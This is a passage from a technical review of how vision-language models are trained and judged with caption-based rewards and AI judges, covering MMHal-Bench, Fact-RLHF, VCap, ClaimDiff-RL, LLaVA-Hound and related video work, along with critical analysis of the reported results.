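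The worked examples in the prompt are inconsistent about unmentioned details. In one, a model describes a panda as large and black and white. The human-written answer mentions neither detail, but the description is accepted because it makes no false claims. In another, a model says that a dog on a beach is near the water. The human-written answer mentions the beach but not water, and the claim is marked as false because "there is no water in the image". Whoever wrote that example could presumably check the photo, but GPT-4 couldn't. The prompt later includes a warning that the human-written answer may be incomplete and an instruction to be "a bit more cautious", but no rule for judging unmentioned details.

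Sun and colleagues warned that short or evasive answers could score well. The scale gives 3 to an uninformative answer without hallucination but 2 to a very informative answer with a hallucination, so a model that avoided every question could average 3. The best model in the paper averaged 2.53. They recommended using LLaVA-Bench alongside MMHal-Bench, so that a model would also need to be helpful.

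Later work found more basic problems. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* compares two models on MMHal-Bench and disagrees with the text-only judge, GPT-4, in 21 of the 96 cases. One question asked how many people were in an image. The reference answer was four, and the model also said four, "a man, a woman, and two children", but GPT-4 marked this as a hallucination. In another case, a model invented a side view of a backpack and GPT-4 missed it. The paper attributes both errors to a lack of information in the text.

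They then made a version in which GPT-4o received the image as well as the text, with the same prompt and scale. The two versions could give opposite results on whether training had helped. After one round of preference training, a LLaVA model's score fell from 2.95 to 2.92 with the text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 3.00 with the judge that received the image. However, the judges were different models, and 96 questions are too few for a small change to be strong evidence.

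Yan and colleagues found that, across a range of models, MMHal-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human evaluation, compared with 0.96 for their own benchmark, which uses the two checks described above. They argue that language models are poor at grading degrees of hallucination and better at answering specific factual questions. That is plausible, but the benchmarks' questions also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. Their benchmark has 4,000 questions, and they removed faulty ones by hand, whereas they judged about a fifth of the MMHal-Bench items they sampled to be invalid.

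Researchers still use MMHal-Bench in 2026, with newer judges. *CHASD* (2026) scored answers with GPT-4o. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) kept the original text-only prompt but used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025. The two papers' MMHal-Bench scores are therefore not directly comparable.

### How much the judge's version matters

Even two versions of the same judge can give very different scores. Zhang and colleagues used the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 to score seven video models on three public benchmarks. The judge compared each answer with a short reference answer and did not receive a caption. The table shows average accuracy for three of the seven models.

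| Model | March version | June version | November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 71.0% | 59.7% | 62.9% |
| LLaVA-Hound-SFT | 74.8% | 62.7% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | 82.0% | 70.8% | 77.6% |

Video-LLaVA's score was more than 11 points lower with the June version of the judge than with the March version. Its March score is slightly higher than the June score of LLaVA-Hound-DPO, the best of the seven models. A reader who compared a March score from one paper with a June score from another could therefore pick the wrong model, and Zhang and colleagues note that many earlier papers didn't report which version was used.

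The seven models ranked in the same order by average accuracy with every version. The order was less stable on individual benchmarks. On MSRVTT-QA, for example, LLaVA-Hound-SFT came second with the March version, joint fifth with the June version and second again with the November version. Fixing the version doesn't remove all variation. *HallusionBench* reports that GPT-4's verdicts varied between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible, and therefore averages three runs.

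Changing the judge's version can also affect training. When Zhang and colleagues built preference pairs for DPO, they took the better answer from those that scored 3 or more and the worse one from those that scored below 3. A harsher judge would score more answers below 3, which would change the pairs and leave some questions with no acceptable answer. Best-of-N is less sensitive because it depends only on which answer to a question scores highest. However, the stable ranking of models doesn't show that two versions of a judge would choose the same best answer to a particular question, because that ranking comes from averages over many answers.

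## Adding ground-truth text to a reward model that also sees the image

In the mixed form of the pipeline, the reward model receives both the image and a caption, because it may misread the image. Sun and colleagues used this approach in 2023 in factually augmented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or Fact-RLHF. They used it to train LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first large vision-language model trained with RLHF.

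### How factually augmented RLHF works

The policy started as a LLaVA model that Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned on 98,000 synthetic conversations and about 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets. They held back another 60,000 conversations, 10,000 for collecting preferences and 50,000 for reinforcement learning.

For each of the 10,000 conversations, the fine-tuned model wrote alternative versions of the last reply, and crowdworkers compared two of them while looking at the image. Their instructions were to choose the reply with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break ties.

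The reward model was a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model adapted to output a single number. Between the image and the user's prompt, its input had a "Factual Information" field containing five COCO captions or, for questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, three human-written rationales. Nothing specified whether the reward model should rely on the caption or the image if they disagreed. The policy never received the captions or rationales, so once trained it needs only an image and a question.

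The reinforcement learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes high-scoring answers more likely in small, limited steps. The prompts were the first questions from the 50,000 conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from another dataset, VQA-v2. Sun and colleagues dropped the later turns of each conversation because the earlier synthetic replies might contain hallucinations. Training maximised

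r − β · KL(π, π₀)

where r is the reward and the KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀. They set β to 0.1 and ran about 500 PPO steps with 512 answers each.

### Points for correct options and penalties for length

Fact-RLHF also changed the reward in ways unrelated to captions. For multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, a correct answer earned 2 points and an incorrect one earned none. An incomplete answer lost 8 points.

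Sun and colleagues had noticed that RLHF made models write longer answers, and that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. They therefore added a length term to the reward, k · n/896, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The coefficient k was −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning questions. An extra 100 tokens therefore lowered the reward by 1.1 points on a general question and 4.5 points on a detailed description, but raised it by 0.3 points on a reasoning question.

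These amounts are large enough that the length term could outweigh a clear difference in quality. Under the pairwise loss used to train the reward model, a 2-point lead means an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

### What the comparison with plain RLHF shows

The main test used a policy with 7 billion parameters. MMBench has 2,974 multiple-choice questions. POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, and its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of objects present that the model finds.

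| Training | Reward model | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 1.8 | 86.3 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

With the 13B reward model, Fact-RLHF scored higher than plain RLHF on three of the four benchmarks. On LLaVA-Bench the difference was only 0.7 points, while moving from a 7B to a 13B reward model had added 5.6 points. On MMBench, Fact-RLHF recovered most of what plain RLHF had lost but still scored slightly below the model without reinforcement learning.

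It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the captions. Sun and colleagues introduce the points for correct options as part of the Fact-RLHF algorithm and describe the length penalty alongside them. They give the coefficients for both in the appendix but don't say whether the plain RLHF runs used them. If those runs didn't, the last two rows differ in the captions, the points for correct options and the length penalty, and each could explain part of the result. Rewarding correct options on A-OKVQA is direct practice for a multiple-choice test like MMBench. The researchers blame plain RLHF's poor MMHal-Bench score on the policy earning reward by writing longer answers, which the length penalty is meant to discourage. Separating the effects would take two more runs, one with only the captions and one with only the other reward terms.

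A higher MMHal-Bench score can mean fewer answers with hallucinations or more informative answers. The gain from Fact-RLHF probably came from more informative answers, because the share of answers with a hallucination was 67% before reinforcement learning and 68% after. The 13B policy's score likewise rose from 2.43 to 2.53 while its hallucination rate went from 55% to 57%. These figures don't support the paper's claim that Fact-RLHF "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs". They also don't show whether Fact-RLHF had a lower hallucination rate than plain RLHF, because the detailed results don't include a plain RLHF model.

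The gain was also uneven across question types, each of which had 12 questions. The 7B model's total rose by about 28 points after Fact-RLHF, with 12 of those points coming from questions that compare objects. Its score fell from 2.08 to 1.83 on questions about something that isn't in the image, which are the most direct test of hallucination. The 13B model improved on those questions but got worse at counting. Such swings are expected with so few questions, and they are a reason to be cautious about a difference of 0.3 in the overall score.

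The lower POPE score looks less worrying because accuracy barely changed. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the Fact-RLHF model was less accurate on one of POPE's three sets of questions and slightly more accurate on the other two, for an average change of about 0.1 points. It answered "yes" less often (42% of the time, compared with 47%), which lowers F1 because F1 counts the objects a model fails to report.

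Text-only GPT-4 graded both open-ended benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench. The scores listed for the original LLaVA suggest that the first was the COCO version of LLaVA-Bench, in which the judge reads captions and object boxes. If so, Fact-RLHF trained the policy with COCO captions as evidence and tested it with a judge that also relied on COCO captions. Even if the photos differed, a policy that had learned to make the kinds of claims captions usually support would do well in both training and testing. MMHal-Bench avoids this overlap because its images come from another collection.

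### An airport that the ground truth does not name

Sun and colleagues print answers to the question "Where is this photo taken?" to show that RLHF made the model more helpful. The ground-truth answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". Before reinforcement learning, the model answered "the Houston airport". After it, the model, now called LLaVA-RLHF, named the George Bush Intercontinental Airport, placed the scene in the baggage claim area and said that a large sign gave the airport's name.

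Houston has a second major airport, William P. Hobby, and the slogan fits both. The photo may well show the one that LLaVA-RLHF named, but the stated ground truth doesn't establish which airport it is. The slogan as quoted also doesn't contain an airport's name, so the model's justification is probably a hallucination even if its guess is right. The shorter answer from before reinforcement learning stays closer to the evidence.

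A caption-fed reward model would have trouble discouraging such an answer, because a typical caption, such as "People with luggage in an airport", fits both airports and doesn't transcribe signs. The captions help most when an answer conflicts with the main content of the image, and much less when the error is a specific detail that sounds plausible. The text-only judge has the same problem. This question is a worked example in the MMHal-Bench grading prompt, where the judge gets the slogan and a list of objects including "Luggage and bags" and "Building", none of which identifies the airport.

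The paper's other example, the motorcycle with no rider, is more convincing. The fine-tuned model answered that the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF gave a better answer, that the motorcycle was parked and the image didn't give enough information, but it then discussed who the rider might be and never clearly stated that there was no rider.

### Reference captions that tell the judge where to look

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) extend the idea from question answering to long captions. Both use a judge that receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption. Vision-language models write the references, so they are no longer ground truth. Both prompts instruct the judge to trust the image whenever it conflicts with the reference, a rule that Fact-RLHF lacked. The reference is mainly a guide to which details to check.

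Suppose the policy describes a photo of a market stall as "Three crates of apples and a sign reading 2.50", and the reference reads "Four crates of apples, a sign reading 3.50 and a dog asleep under the table". A judge that sees the photo can tell that the policy miscounted the crates, got the price right and left out a dog that is really there. A text-only judge that relied on the reference would also mark the correct price as an error.

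In Lu and colleagues' version, the judge looks for facts missing from the policy's caption and for claims that contradict the reference, then checks both against the image. It gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, which combine as

r = 0.05 · correctness + 0.04 · completeness + 0.01 · text quality.

*ClaimDiff-RL* instead has the judge list every difference between the captions and label the errors on each side with a severity. Minor errors of style have a weight of 1, omissions usually 1.25, and false claims 1.6. Let D be the number of differences, E_A the total weight of the policy's errors and E_B that of the reference's errors. The paper tests two rewards:

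actor-only reward = 1 − E_A / (1.6 · D)

relative reward = 1/2 − 1/2 · (E_A − E_B) / (1.6 · D)

The paper also limits the fraction in the relative reward to between −1 and 1. In the market-stall example, the policy's answer has one false claim and one omission, so E_A = 2.85. The reference has one false claim, so E_B = 1.6. With D = 3, the actor-only reward is 0.41 and the relative reward is 0.37. If the judge had taken the reference's price as correct, E_A would have been 4.45 and the actor-only reward would have fallen to 0.07.

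Two further rules make the reward harder to exploit. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because a full reward would favour short captions that make no specific claims. The reward also falls if a caption uses phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" more than about once per 90 words.

### Can a weak reference train a better captioner?

The policy in Lu and colleagues' experiments was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, and the same model wrote the first set of reference captions before training. If the policy only learned to match them, it could hardly improve. The researchers argue that it can exceed them, using a simple probability model. Suppose the image contains N facts, and the reference mentions m of them chosen at random. The policy's caption has c correct facts and k errors. The probability that it covers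 everything in the reference is

P(covered) = [c/N] · [(c − 1)/(N − 1)] · … · [(c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)]

and the probability that all its errors concern facts the reference doesn't mention, so that the judge misses them, is

P(missed) = [(N − m)/N] · [(N − m − 1)/(N − 1)] · … · [(N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)].

If an image contains 20 facts and the reference mentions 3, a caption with 10 correct facts has a 0.11 chance of including all 3, and a caption with 15 has a 0.40 chance. If a caption has two errors, the chance that both go undetected is 0.72 with this reference and 0.24 with one that mentions 10 facts. A longer reference therefore gives stronger feedback, but a caption with every fact and no errors is best whatever the reference. Lu and colleagues conclude that a weak reference slows learning without limiting how good the policy can become.

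That conclusion depends on the reference being a random sample of the facts, but real captions are more likely to mention large, central objects. A reference written by the policy's starting model is likely to leave out the same small details as the policy. If neither mentions price signs, comparing them gives the judge no reason to look at one. The actual reward is also a weighted sum of a model's 0-to-10 scores, so the equations describe an idealised version of it.

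The policy did improve in practice. It was trained with GRPO, which samples several captions for each image (eight here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Its average score rose from 77.9 to 81.5 on CapMAS and from 69.2 to 73.3 on DecapBench, two automatically scored tests of detailed image captions. The researchers then had the trained model write new references and used them to train the original model again, which gave averages of 83.5 and 73.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 and 73.2 in the same set-up. Lu and colleagues state that the second round improved every metric, but in their results DecapBench precision fell from 87.8 to 86.4.

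### What happens without the caption or without the image

The most informative experiment in *VCap* retrains the policy with one of the judge's inputs removed. The scores are averages, as above.

| What the judge received besides the policy's caption | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| Image and reference caption | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Image only | 77.7 | 69.5 |
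| Reference caption only | 81.0 | 71.7 |

The judge produced almost no improvement when given only the image. When given only the reference caption, which made it a text-only judge, it still produced 87% of the full gain on CapMAS and 60% on DecapBench. The loss on DecapBench was mostly in recall, meaning the policy's captions covered fewer of the facts.

Comparison with captions from an untrained copy of the policy helps a surprising amount without the image. This may be because separate attempts by the same model tend to agree about what is plainly visible and differ in what they invent, so agreement with another attempt is some evidence that a claim is true. The comparison wouldn't help with mistakes the model makes every time. If the model always read the sign as "2.80", a text-only judge would reward the error, while a judge with the image might detect it. Lu and colleagues don't test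 this explanation, and the table gives one result for each version.

*ClaimDiff-RL* also finds that a judge with the image benefits from a reference. It starts from a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long captions, which scored 69.5 on Capability, a benchmark of nine kinds of visual detail. It tests two simpler rewards, in which the judge gives the whole caption one score from 0 to 10, with or without a reference. Reinforcement learning with this single score lowered the Capability result to 65.8 without a reference and 67.9 with one. The relative reward raised it to 71.5, while the actor-only reward left it almost unchanged at 69.3. The reference made the drop smaller, but having the judge list individual differences helped more.

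In another of the paper's experiments, a judge looked for faults in the same model's captions of 160 images, first with a human-written reference and then without one. It found an average of 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption with the reference, compared with 0.97 and 0.44 without it. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and some of the extra faults may have been false alarms. Still, the result suggests that a judge with access to an image may not notice a detail until some text mentions it.

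In two studies, using these scores to select training data barely changed the policy's results. Lu and colleagues also had the original model write eight captions per image, then fine-tuned it on the caption with the highest reward for each image. Its CapMAS average fell slightly, from 77.9 to 77.7. Sun and colleagues used the Fact-RLHF reward model to filter LLaVA's training data. Removing 30% to 70% of the examples gave LLaVA-Bench scores of 81.2 to 81.8, compared with 81.0 without filtering. They suggest that choosing good examples never shows the model which of its own answers are wrong, though a weak reward model could also explain their result.

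### Short captions, very long captions and who checks them

A reward can change how much the policy writes as well as how accurately it writes. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the single-score rewards made captions much shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts. Listing errors separately lets developers choose the balance between these two kinds of error. With equal weights for all severities, the relative reward produced 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts per caption. The standard weights gave 1.60 and 0.76, and heavier penalties for severe errors gave 1.32 and 0.92.

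By contrast, Lu and colleagues' policy wrote long captions. They averaged 1,511 words after the second round, compared with between 351 and 497 for the four larger models in the human evaluation. Conciseness affects only the text-quality score, which makes up at most a tenth of the reward, and there is no length penalty like the one in Fact-RLHF. Captions this long may be useful as training data, but few people would want to read them.

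In that evaluation, a judge model compared five models' captions of 500 images and listed possible omissions and errors, which human annotators then confirmed or rejected. VCap had the best average rank, 2.27, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.81. It had the fewest confirmed omissions and the second-fewest confirmed errors. However, the judge found possible errors by comparing captions with each other, so a false detail that appeared only in VCap's much longer captions may have been less likely to reach the annotators. The reward itself agreed with human rankings on 61.1% of pairs. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random choice, but they counted ties as agreement, so the true chance level would be somewhat higher.

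Longer descriptions also brought more errors on video. On VCapsBench, which checks video captions with detailed questions, the first round of training raised accuracy from 63.3% to 71.3%, but the share of answers that conflicted with the video also rose, from 11.8% to 14.0%. The gain on VDC, a second video benchmark, is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's average as 30.8 in one place and 33.8 in another.

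The evidence on hallucinations and missing facts in *ClaimDiff-RL* has a different weakness. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the reference captions, judged the policy during training and counted the faults in the final test. Training could therefore have taught the policy to avoid only the errors that Gemini detects. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct, but this check can't reveal errors that Gemini never flagged. When GPT-5.2 graded the same captions, the rank correlation between its counts and Gemini's was 0.54 for hallucinations and only 0.33 for missing facts.

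## Caption-based rewards for video question answering

In 2024, Zhang, Gui and colleagues used captions in place of the video to train LLaVA-Hound, a vision-language model. Unlike the reward model in Fact-RLHF, their text-only judge could not check the video when a caption was wrong or incomplete.

### From 900,000 videos to 17,000 preference pairs

The researchers collected 450,000 videos from VIDAL, 400,000 from WebVid and 50,000 from ActivityNet, which focuses on human activities. They took ten evenly spaced frames from each video and prompted GPT-4V to write a caption covering changes over time, objects and their attributes, spatial relationships and relevant world knowledge.

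ChatGPT then used 80,000 of the captions to write 240,000 questions with reference answers, three per caption. Its instructions ruled out anything the caption did not contain or imply, so the answers could cover only what GPT-4V had captured from ten frames.

The policy started as Video-LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on the captions and then on the questions and answers, adding image data at both stages. Next they took 20,000 of the same questions and sampled six answers to each from the policy. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5 using the caption and the reference answer, which cost less than $20 in total.

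The researchers paired a random answer that scored 3 or more with a random one that scored below 3, so they dropped any question whose six answers all fell on the same side of that threshold. This left about 17,000 pairs, one for each of roughly 85% of the questions. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO for three epochs.

DPO does not use the size of the gap between the two scores, so an answer that scored 3 can serve as the preferred example just as well as one that scored 5. A pair with scores of 3 and 2 would not exist if ChatGPT had scored either answer one point closer to the other.

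### Agreement with a judge that reads the frames

To check ChatGPT's scores, the researchers took 200 videos from each of the three collections, with one question and two of the policy's answers per video. GPT-4V scored the same answers from the frames, without the caption or the reference answer. After filtering by Microsoft's Azure service, which ran GPT-4V, 490 videos had scores for both answers.

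ChatGPT's scores averaged 2.9 and GPT-4V's averaged 3.5. The Pearson correlation between them was 0.47, so one judge's scores account for about 22% (0.47 squared) of the variation in the other's. When neither judge scored a pair as a tie, the two preferred the same answer more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than three-quarters of ChatGPT's scores were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's, which means within one point because all scores are whole numbers. A one-point difference can still move an answer across the threshold of 3.

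The gap between the averages also matters because some of the rejected answers would have counted as acceptable with GPT-4V's scores and the same threshold. ChatGPT may have penalised true details that the captions left out, or GPT-4V may have missed errors because it had no reference answer. The test can't separate these explanations, because the judges differed in model, evidence and access to the reference answer.

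GPT-4V was also a poor choice for an independent check, because it had written the captions. If it mistook pears for apples when captioning a video, it could easily do so again when judging an answer about it, and the two judges would then agree on a wrong score.

The choice of pairs also made agreement easier. ChatGPT had already ranked one answer above the other in every pair, so the test left out answers it could not separate. Leaving out near-equal scores also tends to raise a correlation. The sample is still relevant to DPO, which trains only on pairs that ChatGPT has separated. But GPT-4V reversed ChatGPT's ranking in up to 30% of the untied pairs. If that rate held across the 17,000 training pairs, as many as 5,000 would be in the wrong order by GPT-4V's standard.

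No human rated any of these answers, so nobody knows which judge was right when they disagreed. The paper describes the agreement as "robust" in its abstract, but says in its discussion that the results "cautiously support" the method. The more cautious wording fits the numbers better.

### What training on the scores achieved

Three existing benchmarks provide better evidence that the scores were useful. DPO raised the policy's average accuracy on them from 62.65% to 70.75%. The gain was largest on MSRVTT-QA, from 58.7% to 70.2%, and smallest on MSVD-QA, from 75.7% to 80.7%. These benchmarks have their own questions and reference answers, and their judge reads no caption, so the policy could not have improved its accuracy simply by matching GPT-4V's captions.

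GPT-3.5 was the judge in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned to write answers that GPT-3.5 scores highly. But the gain appears with all three versions of the judge. Zhang, Gui and colleagues also point out limits of the benchmarks. Some questions are ungrammatical or make no sense, and the reference answers are single words.

Another experiment suggests that the improvement came from the scores and not only from further training on the same questions. The researchers ran DPO without scores, always treating the reference answer as preferred and the policy's own answer as rejected. Average accuracy on questions from the three training collections fell from 66.1% to 62.8%, whereas DPO with ChatGPT's scores raised it to 75.5%.

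Those last figures come from a new benchmark that the researchers built to test longer answers. They wrote its questions and reference answers from detailed captions. They then had ChatGPT grade the replies with captions as evidence, using the same version and threshold as for the training pairs. Part of the benchmark uses videos from the same three collections as the existing benchmarks, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives average accuracy over these collections, with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as the judge throughout.

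| Model | Existing questions | Questions written from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 71.0% | 34.4% |
| LLaVA-Hound before DPO | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-Hound after DPO | 82.0% | 72.0% |

Before DPO, LLaVA-Hound leads Video-LLaVA by 4 points on the existing questions and 29 points on the new ones. The new questions ask for longer answers, which may account for some of the difference. But LLaVA-Hound had also trained on 900,000 captions from the same describer and on questions that ChatGPT had written in the same way, which gave it a large advantage on the new questions. DPO raises the score by similar amounts on the two sets, 7 and 8 points. The new benchmark therefore seems to exaggerate the benefit of the earlier training much more than the benefit of the reward.

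On the caption-based questions for MSVD, DPO raised the share of answers scoring 3 or more from 67.0% to 73.6%, but the average score rose by only 0.03, from 3.09 to 3.12. The extra answers each gained at least one point, which alone would have raised the average by at least 0.066. Some other answers must therefore have lost points, either because fewer scored 4 or 5 or because more scored 1. The same happened on TGIF. One might expect this from training pairs in which a 3 counts for as much as a 5, although the other collections don't show it.

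The researchers also used LLaVA-Hound to rank up to 64 answers from the version of the model before DPO and pick the best one. On the caption-based questions for MSRVTT, a single sampled answer was correct 43.3% of the time, and the top-ranked of 64 answers was correct about 62% of the time. The DPO-trained model did better when it wrote the answer itself, at 68.3%.

### What ten frames and a caption leave out

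Imagine a three-minute video of the market stall. A customer picks up an apple, puts it back and buys some pears while the seller calls out prices. Ten evenly spaced frames are 18 seconds apart, so they may well miss the apple. If a video lasts T seconds and an event at a random moment lasts e seconds, the probability that at least one frame catches the event is

P = min(1, 10 · e / T).

For a two-second event in this video, P is 0.11. In a 12-second clip, the frames are 1.2 seconds apart, so at least one is certain to show the event. Most of LLaVA-Hound's videos were probably closer in length to the short clip. *LLaVA-Video* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts their total length at about 3,000 hours, or an average of 12 seconds per video.

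A frame that captures an event may not be enough to identify it. For example, a frame of the customer's hand on an apple fits both picking it up and putting it back. When several events happen between two frames, GPT-4V has to guess their order or leave them out of the caption. Duration is even harder to determine, because ten frames from a 12-second video and ten from a 12-minute one can look much the same. Unless the caption gives times, the judge can't check a claim that the customer waited for a minute. The frames contain no sound, so the caption can't include the prices that the seller called out. The policy also worked from frames, so it could only have guessed those prices, and a text-only judge would have had no evidence against the guess.

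Like LLaVA-Bench (COCO), LLaVA-Hound's own tests are unlikely to reveal such gaps, because their questions came from the captions. *LLaVA-Video* applied a similar filter to its data, deleting generated answers that began with phrases such as "does not mention".

The results for Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, show some sign of the problem. After DPO, LLaVA-Hound answered 48.9% of the caption-based questions correctly, compared with 68% to 74% for the other three outside collections. Small hand movements are hard to follow in sampled frames, but the figure doesn't show whether the policy or the captions caused the low score.

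Zhang, Wu and colleagues also object to the choice of videos. By their count, 44% of the videos in LLaVA-Hound came from WebVid, where most clips are nearly static. They chose 178,510 videos with more scene changes for their own dataset and sampled one frame per second. GPT-4o described each ten-second segment using the earlier descriptions as context, summarised the story so far every 30 seconds and wrote a final description at the end. They used the descriptions to train a model rather than to score answers, but a text-only judge given such a description could check far more claims about actions and their order. The description would still leave out sound, and each round of summarising could drop details.

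Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *VistaDPO* that LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs fail to account for time. A pair shows the policy which of two whole answers is better, but not when the relevant event happens. They instead had people annotate 3,878 videos with timestamps, key frames and boxes around objects. Some of the rejected answers describe the right events in the wrong order, a mistake that a judge reading a vague caption could easily miss.

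### VLM-RLAIF keeps the video and adds captions

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, had already applied the mixed form of the pipeline to video. Their method, VLM-RLAIF, used the same fine-tuned vision-language model as the judge and as the starting point for the policy. They doubted that this model could fully understand a video by itself, so they split each video into three clips, captioned each clip and joined the captions into one account. The judge received this account along with the video, the question and two answers, and chose the better answer.

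| | LLaVA-Hound | VLM-RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | ChatGPT | a fine-tuned vision-language model of the same kind as the policy |
| Visual input to the judge | none | the video |
| Text evidence | one caption and a reference answer | joined captions of three clips |
| Verdict | score from 1 to 5 | choice between two answers |
| Preference pairs | about 17,000 | 40,000 |
| Training | DPO | a reward model, then PPO |

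The verdicts became training data for a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, which then scored the policy's answers during PPO. Captions are used only for labelling, so they influence the reward through the preferences the reward model learned.

Ahn and colleagues tested how much the captions helped. The table shows results on a benchmark that rates answers about videos on five qualities, including understanding of time.

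| Training | Average of five ratings | Understanding of time |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.75 | 2.28 |
| Judge without captions | 3.21 | 2.78 |
| Judge with one caption | 3.37 | 2.97 |
| Judge with captions of three clips | 3.49 | 3.23 |

More than 60% of the improvement in the average came without captions. Captions account for the rest, and for nearly half of the improvement in understanding of time. Going from one caption to three helped most on that measure, probably because three captions in sequence preserve at least a rough order of events. The results support using captions to help a weak judge that also has the video, but the researchers did not test this judge with captions alone.

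The two teams disagree about which weakness matters more. Zhang, Gui and colleagues question whether a model like the policy can judge the accuracy of answers about a video, and they instead used a stronger language model that can't see the video. They also report that LLaVA-Hound beat VLM-RLAIF, by 80.7% to 76.4% on MSVD-QA and by 70.2% to 63.0% on MSRVTT-QA. These results don't show which kind of reward is better, because LLaVA-Hound was already well ahead before preference training. Preference training added 5.0 and 11.5 points to its scores on the two benchmarks, and 9.2 and 10.6 points to VLM-RLAIF's. The VLM-RLAIF figures also come from its own paper, which may have used a different version of the ChatGPT judge, and changing the version can by itself shift scores by several points.

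### What video rewards read in 2025 and 2026

Later projects have mostly stopped using a caption in place of the video. *Oracle-RLAIF* (Shi, Glatt and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same fine-tuned model as VLM-RLAIF but drops both the captions and the trained reward model. Instead, a stronger vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, ranks several of the policy's answers by quality and relevance to the video. The training method compares this ranking with the policy's own ranking of the answers by probability and penalises mistakes near the top most heavily. Shi and colleagues report better results than VLM-RLAIF, but they changed the judge, the form of the feedback and the optimiser together, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing the captions.

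*PaMi-VDPO* (2025) avoids scoring answers altogether. It takes a question and a correct answer from existing training data, then alters the video. Let v⁺ be the original video, v⁻ the altered one, and R the DPO-style score that the policy gives to answer y. The loss is

L = −log σ(β · [R(y | q, v⁺) − R(y | q, v⁻)]).

Training therefore makes the answer more likely with the original video than with the altered one. This method has no judge that could introduce caption errors, but it depends on choosing the right alteration. If the question is about the price of apples and the altered video still shows the sign, training lowers the probability of a correct answer. *LeanPO* (2025) also tries to avoid an outside judge, by building its pairs from the model's own responses. It says that video data is usually labelled by people or by strong models such as GPT-4V, and criticises the expense.

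*AVC-DPO* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write video captions. The captions are the answers being judged, so the reward is not caption-based in LLaVA-Hound's sense. The model captions each video once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that stresses either timing or spatial detail. A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scores both captions, and the researchers keep pairs whose scores differ by more than 5 points. The paper doesn't state outright whether the judge also receives the video. Training on only 711 spatial-detail pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a captioning benchmark from 43.9% to 51.1%, but its captions grew to about 680 tokens, too long for tasks that call for one sentence.

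Judges can be unreliable even when they see the video. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 28 such judges on 1,563 pairs of answers in *VideoRewardBench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing the better answer 63.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 57.0% of the time. These figures understate how well the judges would do on ordinary questions, because the researchers had removed many easy ones, including those that a strong model could answer without the video. They are still another reason not to treat GPT-4V's verdicts in the LLaVA-Hound test as the truth.

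Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *VideoJudge* that text-only Qwen3 judges did worse than Qwen2.5-VL judges, and concluded that video input is crucial for this task. The result counts against caption-based rewards only if the text-only judges had good captions, since a judge with no description of the video would probably do badly.

In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained VideoDRM, a reward model that reads up to 180 frames. To make its 35,000 video preference pairs, they sampled replies to questions with known answers. A small text-only model, Qwen3-4B, extracted the final answer from each reply and compared it with the known one. Correct replies became the preferred examples. As in *VisionThink*, this judge needs no caption because it only compares short answers. When VideoDRM picked the best of eight replies on one benchmark, accuracy rose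 from 44.7% to 63.5%, excluding questions where all the replies were right or all were wrong.

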